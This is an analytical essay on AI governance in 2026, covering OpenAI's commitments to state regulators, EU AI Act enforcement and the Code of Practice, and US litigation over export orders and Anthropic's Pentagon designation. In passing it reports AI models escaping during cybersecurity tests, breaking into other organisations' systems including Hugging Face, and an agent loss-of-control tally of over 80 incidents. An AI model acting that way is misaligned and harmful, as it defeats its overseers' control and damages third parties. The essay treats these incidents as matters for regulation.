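OpenAI kept one of its more easily checked promises in September 2026. The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about seven weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published that October, called this "the bare minimum". That description is fair, since a company can keep a promise with a date and a number by doing exactly the minimum, but outsiders can also verify that the company has kept it.

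The other promises are harder to check. In early September, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed 20 commitments and marked only five as clearly met. It listed eight more as "presumed compliant", mostly because no public information suggested otherwise. It found possible breaches of three: the directors' duty to put the mission first on safety, the resources the company must give the Foundation, and the independence of the company's board. The coalition found no sign that the committee had its own staff, so a few part-time directors may be overseeing thousands of employees.

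The Hugging Face breach in July was the most serious test. On June 27 OpenAI's security staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the company's models, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on July 4. The company repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. The committee has authority over both the development and release of models, so it could have intervened. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but has not said whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

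These decisions look careless in hindsight. They would breach the directors' duty only if the directors were involved and considered something other than the mission, such as the risk of falling behind a competitor. Nobody has published evidence of that.

Both states have since taken legal steps. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on November 2 that Delaware's Department of Justice had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. Two weeks later, Bonta sued the Foundation and the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The claims on its first page, unfair competition and public nuisance, do not depend on the memorandum, although the alleged culture sounds like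 a breach of the 2025 promises.

Bonta had practical reasons to choose those laws. They apply to the company directly, and he can argue that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards without proving what its directors were thinking. Unlike the memorandum, the unfair competition law also carries penalties. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents in more than 80 incidents. If each incident counted as one violation, 80 would cost the two defendants $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count each misled customer instead, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money.

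The complaint also casts doubt on the memorandum's provisions for sharing information. OpenAI had promised quarterly meetings between its senior staff and Bonta's office, and "timely information about its operations". But Bonta needed subpoenas to investigate the breach, and he alleges that OpenAI answered them with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted communications.

In each state, an elected attorney general decides how firmly to enforce the agreement. A future attorney general could decide not to pursue a breach, and would not have to amend the agreement to do so. *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reports that a new political group linked to the AI industry paid for a burst of advertising during Delaware's 2026 Democratic primary for attorney general.

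OpenAI's planned share offering, which its finance chief expects in 2027 or sooner, may be the next test. The memorandum requires 21 days' notice if the Foundation is about to agree to a change of control or a material reduction in the rights attached to its special shares, but not for an offering as such. California would have those 21 days to examine the change, with experts paid for by the Foundation, and could stop it only by persuading a court.

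## European codes and commitments backed by statute

California and Delaware had to make their demands on OpenAI under charity law because no AI statute gave them a say over its restructuring. The European Union has the AI Act, adopted in 2024. Under the Act, the European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and national authorities enforce much of the rest. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, called this division of enforcement a hybrid model.

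The Act allows two kinds of voluntary promises. A developer can sign a code of practice that sets out how to meet its legal duties. If the Commission is worried about a particular model, the developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

### Writing the Code of Practice

Since August 2, 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Under Article 55, providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 does not define how many tests are enough.

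The code was supposed to fill in these details. Under Article 56, codes had to be ready by May 2, 2025. If no code was finished by August 2, or if the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) found the code inadequate, the Commission could write common rules itself. Companies that disliked a draft therefore could not count on avoiding detailed rules by letting the talks fail.

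Independent experts wrote the code, and the AI Office consulted more than 1,400 stakeholders. The office published it on July 10, 2025, two months late because stakeholders disagreed, according to Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The original wording of Article 56, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by a formal act. The Commission instead left the code voluntary and, together with a board of member states' representatives, confirmed that it was an adequate way to show compliance.

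### What the safety chapter requires before a release

The code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the chapter on safety and security is only for providers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to take these steps before releasing such a model:

1. It writes a safety framework that includes its criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and gives the framework to the AI Office.
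2. It identifies the model's systemic risks. Every signatory must examine four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model.
3. It tests the model and normally has independent outsiders test it too. It can skip the outsiders if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.
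4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable under its own criteria, with a margin for error. If they are not, it does not release the model.
5. It sends the AI Office a report explaining the decision. It can take up to 15 more working days over the full report if it submits an interim version by the release date.

The fourth step resembles the promise that companies made in Seoul in 2024 and shares its weakness, since the company still chooses its own criteria. But the Seoul promise gave no official a right to see the company's reasoning, while under the code the company sends it to the AI Office, which can demand more documents. The code is not a licensing system, because the AI Office does not approve the release.

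The chapter also requires signatories to assign four jobs within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, monitoring it and providing assurance that the controls work. These are similar to the four layers in the White House accord of September 2026, but the EU has published guidance on its version. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyzes the wording and gives companies a detailed checklist. The people with these jobs must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's safety committee, which has no visible staff of its own, might have trouble meeting that requirement.

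### Who signed, and what they gained

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

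Meta has the same duties under the Act as Google, but by signing the code Google gained a recognized way to show that it has met them. Google's staff can check their work against the code, while Meta's must explain why different practices satisfy a very general article of law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office focuses on whether signatories adhere to the code. A company that demonstrates compliance another way should expect more questions.

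Signing the code may also reduce a fine. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting the amount, and has written that it may do so "favourably", as PYMNTS reported. This helps only a company that has kept to the code reasonably well, since the Commission could hardly give a company credit for commitments it had ignored.

Adherence to the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", according to the text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. A signatory could follow every step and still lose a case if the Commission, and then a court, thought that Article 55 required more.

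The Commission cannot fine a company simply for breaking the code. *Article 101* of the AI Act lists the grounds for a fine: infringing the Act, failing to answer a request for information properly, ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, and refusing access to a model for evaluation. If a signatory skipped the outside evaluators, the Commission would have to show that this also breached the Act. It should often be able to do so, since the company would have abandoned its chosen method of showing compliance, but the company could argue that its internal tests were just as good.

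The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with sales of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million. For companies with sales below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which can be a very large share of their revenue.

### Enforcement since August 2, 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Its enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, but only for models that reached the market after the duties began. For older models, the powers start in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Developers replace their models so often that this exception should not cover many important ones for long.

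The AI Office had already been holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses a company's safety practices with the company's staff. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these talks as a "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where they are not enough. This reserved right is much like those American officials have used, except that a developer can look up the powers and the maximum fine in advance.

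On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of the most powerful models received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She did not name the companies. Each request was titled a "simple request for information", but a company that fails to comply can be fined.

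After their models broke into other organizations' systems over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). An American official in the same position could have asked again or threatened to use an unrelated power.

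By early December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act extends that far. Their argument is fairly strong for a model that has never been on the market, but weaker if the company was testing a version of a product it already sold in Europe.

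OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code's safety chapter, which covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development. If the Act does not apply to testing before release, their promises about that stage are not backed by a statutory duty, and breaking one would have roughly the same consequences as breaking a White House pledge.

If the European Commission decides to examine a model itself, it can demand far more access than private evaluators have obtained by agreement. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, allows access to extend to source code, model weights and everything the company's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the company turn off logging of the evaluators' activity. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. Accenture would have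 trouble qualifying as an evaluator of Anthropic, which pays it for the same kind of work.

### How commitments work under Article 93

*Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern". Although a recall is the harshest measure, the article sets no test for it beyond the general condition that a request be "necessary and appropriate".

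A case that ends in commitments would go through four steps:

1. The AI Office opens a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests any measure. This step is optional.
2. The provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk. For example, it might promise to run all its cyber tests on computers with no internet connection.
3. The Commission decides whether to accept. If it does, it can make the commitments binding by a formal decision.
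4. In the same decision, the Commission can declare that there are "no further grounds for action", which closes the matter.

These steps resemble the private bargaining that brought Anthropic's Fable 5 back online. The table compares the European decision with a private letter like the one Lutnick sent to Anthropic on June 30.

| Question | Commitment decision under Article 93 | Private letter from an agency |
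|---|---|---|
| What is the legal basis? | An article of the AI Act written for this purpose | Some other power, such as export control, which may not fit the promises |
| Must the official give reasons? | Yes, under the EU treaties | Often no more than the official chooses to include |
| Can outsiders read it? | Probably, without business secrets, but the Act sets no clear duty to publish | Only if one side releases it or somebody leaks it |
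| What follows from a breach? | The Commission can reopen the case and may be able to impose a fine with a known ceiling | The agency decides whether to use the power it reserved |
| Can the company appeal? | Yes, to the EU courts | Perhaps, if a court accepts that the letter is open to review |

The European decision is better on every row, though its advantage on publication is smaller than one might expect. Neither Article 93 nor the procedural regulation expressly requires the Commission to publish such a decision. The regulation does let the Commission ask companies which parts of a decision they consider confidential, so its drafters evidently expected other people to read some decisions. Anyone in the EU can also request a document from the Commission, which can refuse in order to protect commercial interests.

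Outsiders have less say than in competition cases, because Article 93 does not require a market test like the one in the SAP case. A company that builds products on a model and has complained to the AI Office can give its views before the Commission closes formal proceedings, but a structured dialogue may end the matter before proceedings begin.

The rules on breached commitments also have a gap. SAP can be fined just for departing from its commitments, but Article 101 of the AI Act has no equivalent ground for AI commitments. It covers failure to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93", and the procedural regulation treats requested measures and binding commitments separately. If a developer broke its promise to test offline, the Commission could reopen the case. To impose a fine, it might have to prove that the developer had also infringed the Act, or formally request the offline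 testing and wait for the developer to refuse. The Commission could argue that a binding commitment is in effect a requested measure, but no court has ruled on this.

The Commission can also reopen closed proceedings if the measures did not work, the company supplied misleading information, or the systemic risk changed significantly. Before imposing a fine in a reopened case, it must still send the company its preliminary findings, let it see the documents behind them, and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company's outside lawyers and experts can usually read the full file under confidentiality rules. Anthropic had no similar opportunity before the American order took effect.

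The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an infringement seems likely at first sight. A European shutdown could therefore be nearly as sudden as the one in June. A company might respond that the Commission had given itself too much power, because the parts of the Act it cited as authority for the regulation cover evaluations and "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards", which seem narrower than a power to block a model.

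The EU's Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, which reproduces one of the explanatory notes that precede the law. In practice, a company would first go to the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, usually within two months. For fines, the judges can cancel, reduce or increase the amount, as well as check whether the Commission acted lawfully.

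No commitment decision under Article 93 is publicly known. The spokesperson's December statement suggests that the Commission had taken no formal step against OpenAI or Anthropic beyond asking questions. The Commission could be holding a structured dialogue with another company in private, but for now all the advantages in the table are theoretical.

### X's undertaking about Grok

A completed European case dates from 2024 and falls under data protection law. In May, Elon Musk's social network X began using Europeans' public posts to train xAI's chatbot, Grok. X later added a setting that let users opt out, but the data use was on by default, and many people learned of the setting only in late July.

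X's European headquarters is in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises it for the whole EU. That August the regulator used a section of Irish law meant for urgent cases to ask the Irish High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit the use of the posts. It had never before used this power as X's lead European supervisor. X called the requested order unwarranted and overbroad.

On August 8, X gave the court an undertaking to stop training Grok on posts it had collected from EU users between May 7 and August 1, 2024. The undertaking was to last until the court had dealt with the case. On September 4, X agreed to make it permanent, and the court struck out the proceedings without deciding whether the training had been lawful.

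Because X had made its promise to a court, breaking it could be contempt, and the regulator would not first have to prove that the training broke data protection law. The case took about a month, and few regulators have secured a permanent change in how a company trains an AI model so quickly.

However, the promise covered only posts from a period of less than three months, and X did not promise to keep later posts out of Grok's training. The public announcements did not address what would happen to a version of Grok already trained on the posts. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner whose group noyb filed complaints against X in nine countries, noted that the court papers were not public. From what he knew of the hearing, he thought the regulator had challenged X's safeguards rather than the legality of the training itself.

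The regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, for its opinion on AI training in general. In December 2024 the board answered that a company could sometimes rely on its "legitimate interests" to train a model on personal data, depending on the facts, but this did not settle whether X could. In April 2025 the Irish regulator opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' posts to train Grok, much the same question the court had not decided.

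### Objections and replies

Some critics think AI companies had too much influence over the code. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, complained in 2025 that model developers had attended workshops with the drafters that most other participants could not join. Virkkunen did little to counter this impression when she launched the code. "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the code is aligned with their needs," she said in a statement quoted by AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories also have a continuing role through a task force that discusses how to apply the code.

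The Commission can defend the code by noting that independent experts wrote it, that the AI Office chairs the task force, and that Meta found it too strict to sign. Meta's refusal is weak evidence, because a code can be too strict for one company and still too lenient overall. A stronger defense is that developers know things about their models that a regulator needs to learn, and that the code does not replace the law. If companies persuaded the drafters to accept a weak standard, the Commission can still argue that Article 55 requires more. It must also review the code at least every two years.

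Others object to the pace of enforcement. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported his remarks and a New York Times finding that the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people. In July the office's evaluation unit had 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By November civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

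EU officials insist the law is strong enough because companies must reduce risks or face large fines and even bans (Digital Journal, 2026, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it was "high time" for developers to get their house in order, and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

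Four months without a fine is not slow for the Commission, which took about ten months to get from opening its SAP investigation to a final decision, even though SAP was willing to settle. But SAP's support contracts change slowly, while an AI developer may release two or three new models in ten months. A threat to recall a model is also more believable from an office with enough engineers to work out what is wrong with the model.

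Industry has nearly the opposite worry. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, told the Commission that its draft procedural rules needed stronger rights of defense and better protection for model security. The security request has some merit, because if a regulator obtains a copy of a model's weights, a spy could steal them from the regulator as well as from the developer.

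Settlements also leave the law undecided. X's undertaking ended the only case in which the High Court might have ruled on Grok's training data, so other developers learned very little about what they could do with Europeans' posts. The scope of the AI Act's research exemption could stay unsettled in the same way. If OpenAI offered to isolate its test computers and the Commission accepted, Europeans would be somewhat safer, but nobody would know whether the Act covers a model that escapes before release. The next developer could then refuse to cooperate, arguing that the Act doesn't apply.

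There is good reason to accept commitments when a problem is urgent, since a court ruling takes years and an unsafe test environment needs fixing now. The case for them is weaker once the company has fixed the problem, as OpenAI says it largely has, because a settlement then saves little time and still leaves the public without a ruling on whether the Act applies to internal testing. The Commission could partly fill that gap by explaining in its decision why it thinks the Act does apply. A developer that disagreed would at least have a published argument to contest.

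## When courts can review letters, requests and agreements

A developer can challenge a European commitment decision in the EU courts. In the United States, anyone who wants a judge to review an official's letter or request must show that there is a final decision, that the law allows a suit over it, that the decision harmed them, and that the dispute is ongoing. A challenge to the federal government's dealings with AI developers can fail on any of these requirements before a judge considers whether officials acted lawfully.

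### Whether there is a final decision

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets people sue over "final agency action". The Supreme Court set out the test for this in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The action must complete the agency's decision-making, and it must settle rights or obligations or have other legal consequences. In that case, Oregon ranchers and irrigation districts challenged a federal opinion on two endangered fish because the opinion threatened their water supply. Although it was formally only advice to another agency, the opinion met the test because that agency would have risked penalties by ignoring it.

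Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter of June 12, 2026 would easily meet the test for court review, because he signed it as head of the department, made it effective at once and threatened penalties. The soundboard companies lost in 2018 because the letter they challenged came from FTC staff and did not commit the agency's commissioners, and the companies could still have asked the commissioners for a formal opinion. A warning from Lutnick is therefore easier to challenge in court than the same warning from a CAISI tester.

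An agency cannot avoid court review by reserving the right to change its decision. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the Corps had told a peat-mining company that its land contained protected wetlands, then argued that this finding was not final because new information might change it. The Supreme Court let the company sue, reasoning that agencies can revise most of their decisions.

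Requests usually fail the second half of the test. Without breaking any law, OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone in June, and Anthropic could have given Mythos 5.1 to the British institute in September. A judge could recognize the practical pressure on both companies and still find that the requests had no legal consequences.

Courts can sometimes review even informal statements. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on X that, "effective immediately", no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that he had no power to order this, and argued that the post therefore could not have been a final action. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The argument would have put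 the clearest abuses beyond review. Hegseth headed the department, his wording allowed no exceptions, and the department could enforce the ban quietly by giving contracts to other companies. But Lin also found that five other agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, had not taken final action, although they had started to remove Anthropic's products from their systems.

### The exemption for export controls

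Even a final order may not be reviewable under the APA. 50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts officials' actions under the Export Control Reform Act from the APA's rules on procedure and judicial review. A company that receives an is-informed letter therefore can't argue, as it could against most agencies, that officials ignored the evidence or failed to explain their decision. Legion LegalTech's suit over the June order relied partly on the APA, so the government would probably have raised this objection first.

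A challenger can still claim that an agency acted entirely outside its powers, or "ultra vires". The Supreme Court made such claims very hard to win in *NRC v. Texas* (2025), in which Texas and a landowning business objected to a license to store nuclear waste. The challenger must show that the agency acted "contrary to a specific prohibition" in a statute, not merely that it misread its powers. The claim is also unavailable if Congress has provided another adequate route to court or closed off all other routes. Congress has done neither explicitly for export controls, so the claim probably survives there. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese company that Commerce had blacklisted over forced labor brought such a claim. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered it and found it unlikely to succeed.

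Under this test, a challenger to the June order might do better to argue that a chatbot's answers are "informational materials", because the statute expressly forbids using its power over emerging technology to control those. A more intuitive objection is that the government never identified Fable 5 as an emerging technology through the required process, but the statute does not expressly forbid controls on technology that has not gone through that process. If the challenger made the informational-materials argument, the government could fall back on its military-intelligence regulation.

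Courts are more likely to review constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), which concerned a gay employee dismissed by the CIA, the Supreme Court held that a statute does not bar constitutional claims unless Congress clearly says so. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the President had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A statute barred review of the President's decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that the company should have been shown the unclassified evidence and given a chance to answer it.

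Anthropic says it had 90 minutes' notice in June and heard the government's evidence only verbally, so it could have made a similar complaint. It would have had to show that the order took away something the law protects, such as its existing contracts, and the government would have replied that the danger left no time for a hearing. Even a win might have changed little at first. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had denied Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, a proper chance to respond before labeling it a "Chinese military company". According to Judge Lin's summary of the ruling, the court sent the matter back to the department but left the label in place.

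### Whether a customer can sue

Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have "standing". Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a plaintiff needs a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would probably remedy. Anthropic could easily have shown this in June. Its customers would have had a harder time, because the government gave orders to Anthropic, and Anthropic then decided to shut off access for everyone.

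The Supreme Court's decision in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025) helps such customers. It let fuel producers challenge the approval of California's emissions rules for cars, because rules that push car makers toward electric vehicles predictably reduce fuel sales. It was just as predictable that a company unable to check its users' nationality would have to turn them all away. Anthropic restored Fable the day after Lutnick withdrew the order, which is good evidence that a ruling against the order would have helped Anthropic's customers.

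A customer who objects to an informal request has a harder case. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several social media users sued, claiming that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate content and the plaintiffs could not link particular removals to particular requests.

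Under that decision, a developer's public statements may determine whether its customers can sue. Someone who wanted GPT-5.6 in June could point out that OpenAI had planned an open launch and changed its plans at the government's request. A researcher who wanted Mythos 5.1 in September would have much less evidence, because Anthropic declined to comment on the request.

### Whether a withdrawn order ends the case

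Once the government withdraws an order, a judge may have nothing left to cancel. The case is then moot, which can prevent a new ruling or undo an existing one. In *U.S. Ordnance v. State Department* (2007), a gun maker sued over the government's refusal to let it export machine guns and lost in district court. The D.C. Circuit found that the case had become moot and vacated the district court's ruling.

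A lawsuit does not necessarily end when the defendant voluntarily stops the challenged conduct, since otherwise an agency could drop an order whenever it was about to lose and bring it back later. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government removed Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, from the No Fly List during his lawsuit. An official declared that Fikre would not return to the list "based on the currently available information". The Supreme Court unanimously held that this did not end the case. The government had to show that it could not reasonably be expected to repeat its conduct, and the declaration did not rule out relisting him for doing the same things again.

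Lutnick's letter of June 30 gives Anthropic less assurance than Fikre had, because it expressly mentions reimposing a license requirement. That wording should weaken any claim that a case over the June order is moot, since the government must prove that the restriction won't return. Judge Lin used similar reasoning in August 2026. She refused to rely on the fact that the Pentagon had stopped its conduct toward Anthropic, because officials still defended that conduct and would not agree to an order against repeating it.

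The government could reasonably reply that every agency can regulate again, whether or not it says so in a letter. In *National Black Police Association v. District of Columbia* (1997), the D.C. Circuit held that a legislature's power to reenact a repealed law does not by itself keep a case from becoming moot. The government could add that a new license requirement would respond to new facts and so would raise a different dispute.

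That reply is stronger against some claims than others. A claim that Amazon's jailbreak was too minor to justify the order is probably moot, because a new order would concern some other flaw. A claim that export law does not cover a hosted model at all would apply equally to the next order, so a judge has more reason to decide it now.

Courts can also hear a dispute of a kind that always ends before they can fully review it, if the same plaintiff can reasonably expect to face the same action again. The Supreme Court has treated two years as too short for full review, so 18 days would be short enough. Legion dropped its suit before any judge could consider either exception. A claim for money would have survived the withdrawal, but the APA does not provide damages and the federal government is immune from most claims of this kind.

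### When a request becomes unlawful pressure

Officials can urge a company to do almost anything, but under the First Amendment they can't use threats to suppress speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission had no power to ban books, but it thanked distributors in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer also visited one distributor to check what had happened to the listed books. The Supreme Court treated the notices as censorship, reasoning that people do not lightly ignore an official's "thinly veiled threats".

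The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, alleged that New York's chief financial regulator had offered to overlook insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with the NRA. The Court unanimously let the claim proceed. A plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, viewed in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech. Courts look at the official's wording and tone, whether the official had power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

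Some of the government's statements to AI developers would count heavily under this test. When BIS head Jeffrey Kessler warned developers in July, he had power over their exports and publicly mentioned the consequences.

But Kessler was pressing companies to submit models for review, which is not clearly a restriction on speech. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a model's release or its answers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. If a court took the same view of GPT-5.6, OpenAI would have to argue that the request was in effect an unauthorized order, and would again face the rules on final action.

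Such claims are also hard to prove, because officials often make requests by phone and a plaintiff can't normally demand their records until a judge has found the complaint plausible. A company that claims retaliation must also show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's action, and the government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway. Even a plaintiff with a strong case may win little. In the NRA's case, an appeals court held in 2025 that the regulator was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

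A company that has accepted terms seldom sues. By agreeing, it has created evidence that it acted voluntarily. It may also have more to lose than to gain, since a court could at most cancel a restriction that officials have already lifted, while the officials would keep many other ways to cause it trouble. It would be unlawful for them to punish the company for suing, but the company would have to prove that the lawsuit was their reason. OpenAI disliked the request about GPT-5.6 and had its model on sale 13 days later, long before a lawsuit would have made any real progress.

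The plaintiffs in *Bantam Books* were publishers, because the distributor had returned its unsold copies and did not sue. AI customers resemble those publishers in that much of the harm from a restriction falls on them and they have no deal with the government to protect. But they usually know less than the developer about what officials said, which makes standing and coercion harder to prove.

### Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon

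Anthropic did sue when it had no deal to protect. In fall 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He threatened to label it a supply chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

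Anthropic refused publicly. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth published his ban on X about an hour later. Formal designations under two statutes followed in early March. Congress requires challenges under one of those statutes to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so on March 9 Anthropic filed one case there and another on the other side of the country. Export law offers no comparable route to court, which may be one reason the company negotiated in June.

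Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything in August, but a month later the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| Question | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Which statute? | 10 U.S.C. 3252, on national security systems | 41 U.S.C. 4713, on information technology that agencies buy |
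| Who can pose a risk? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Did Anthropic fit? | No. The statute concerns covert acts, and Anthropic stated its terms openly | Yes. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and they had stopped some government tasks |
| Was there fair notice? | No, and no emergency excused the failure | Yes. The department promptly gave its reasons and a chance to contest them |
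| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes, for public criticism of the government | No. Anthropic had refused an essential contract term |
| What did the court do? | Canceled the designation and barred enforcement (August 27) | Left the exclusion in force (September 25) |

The difference in wording explains part of the disagreement, because an American company with strict contract terms fits more easily under "any person" than under "adversary". The courts also disagree about notice and free speech, which the wording does not explain because those questions concern the same events and the same Constitution.

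### What the lawsuits brought out

The California case produced a public record, and no comparable one exists for the June export dispute. It includes emails between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Under Secretary Emil Michael, and the government's entire written justification, a four-page memorandum. Michael wrote the memorandum while negotiating with Anthropic and dated it one business day after Hegseth's post. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about a new contract, "I think we are very close here."

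In the lawsuit, officials also had to defend their factual claims. The memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model after the department has deployed it, and the government did not dispute this. Its lawyers instead emphasized that a future version might contain hidden flaws, a risk that Lin noted applies to many defense suppliers. No official has similarly had to defend or abandon the claims about Amazon's jailbreak.

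Lin gave her reasons in a 59-page public order, which other contractors can now cite. The court also gave Anthropic firmer relief than Lutnick's letter did. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, the court declared the government's actions unlawful, canceled the designation and Hegseth's wider ban, and barred officials from carrying them out. After June 30, by contrast, Anthropic had its models back but no protection against a similar order.

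Still, a court can give a supplier only limited relief. Lin's order does not make the Pentagon buy Claude, and the department may drop Anthropic by lawful means. She also rejected Anthropic's ultra vires claim against the President's directive. That claim differed from one about export powers, but its failure in a case that Anthropic otherwise won shows that a company can't rely much on this type of argument.

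### Costs and delays

Some stages of litigation moved quickly. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction in California 17 days after it sued, about as long as the whole export dispute lasted, though the final ruling took five and a half months.

The company did worse in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military technology during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The designation therefore stayed in force through the May hearing and several extra rounds of briefs. One round came in July and August, after the court had joined a second petition to the first, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation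 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

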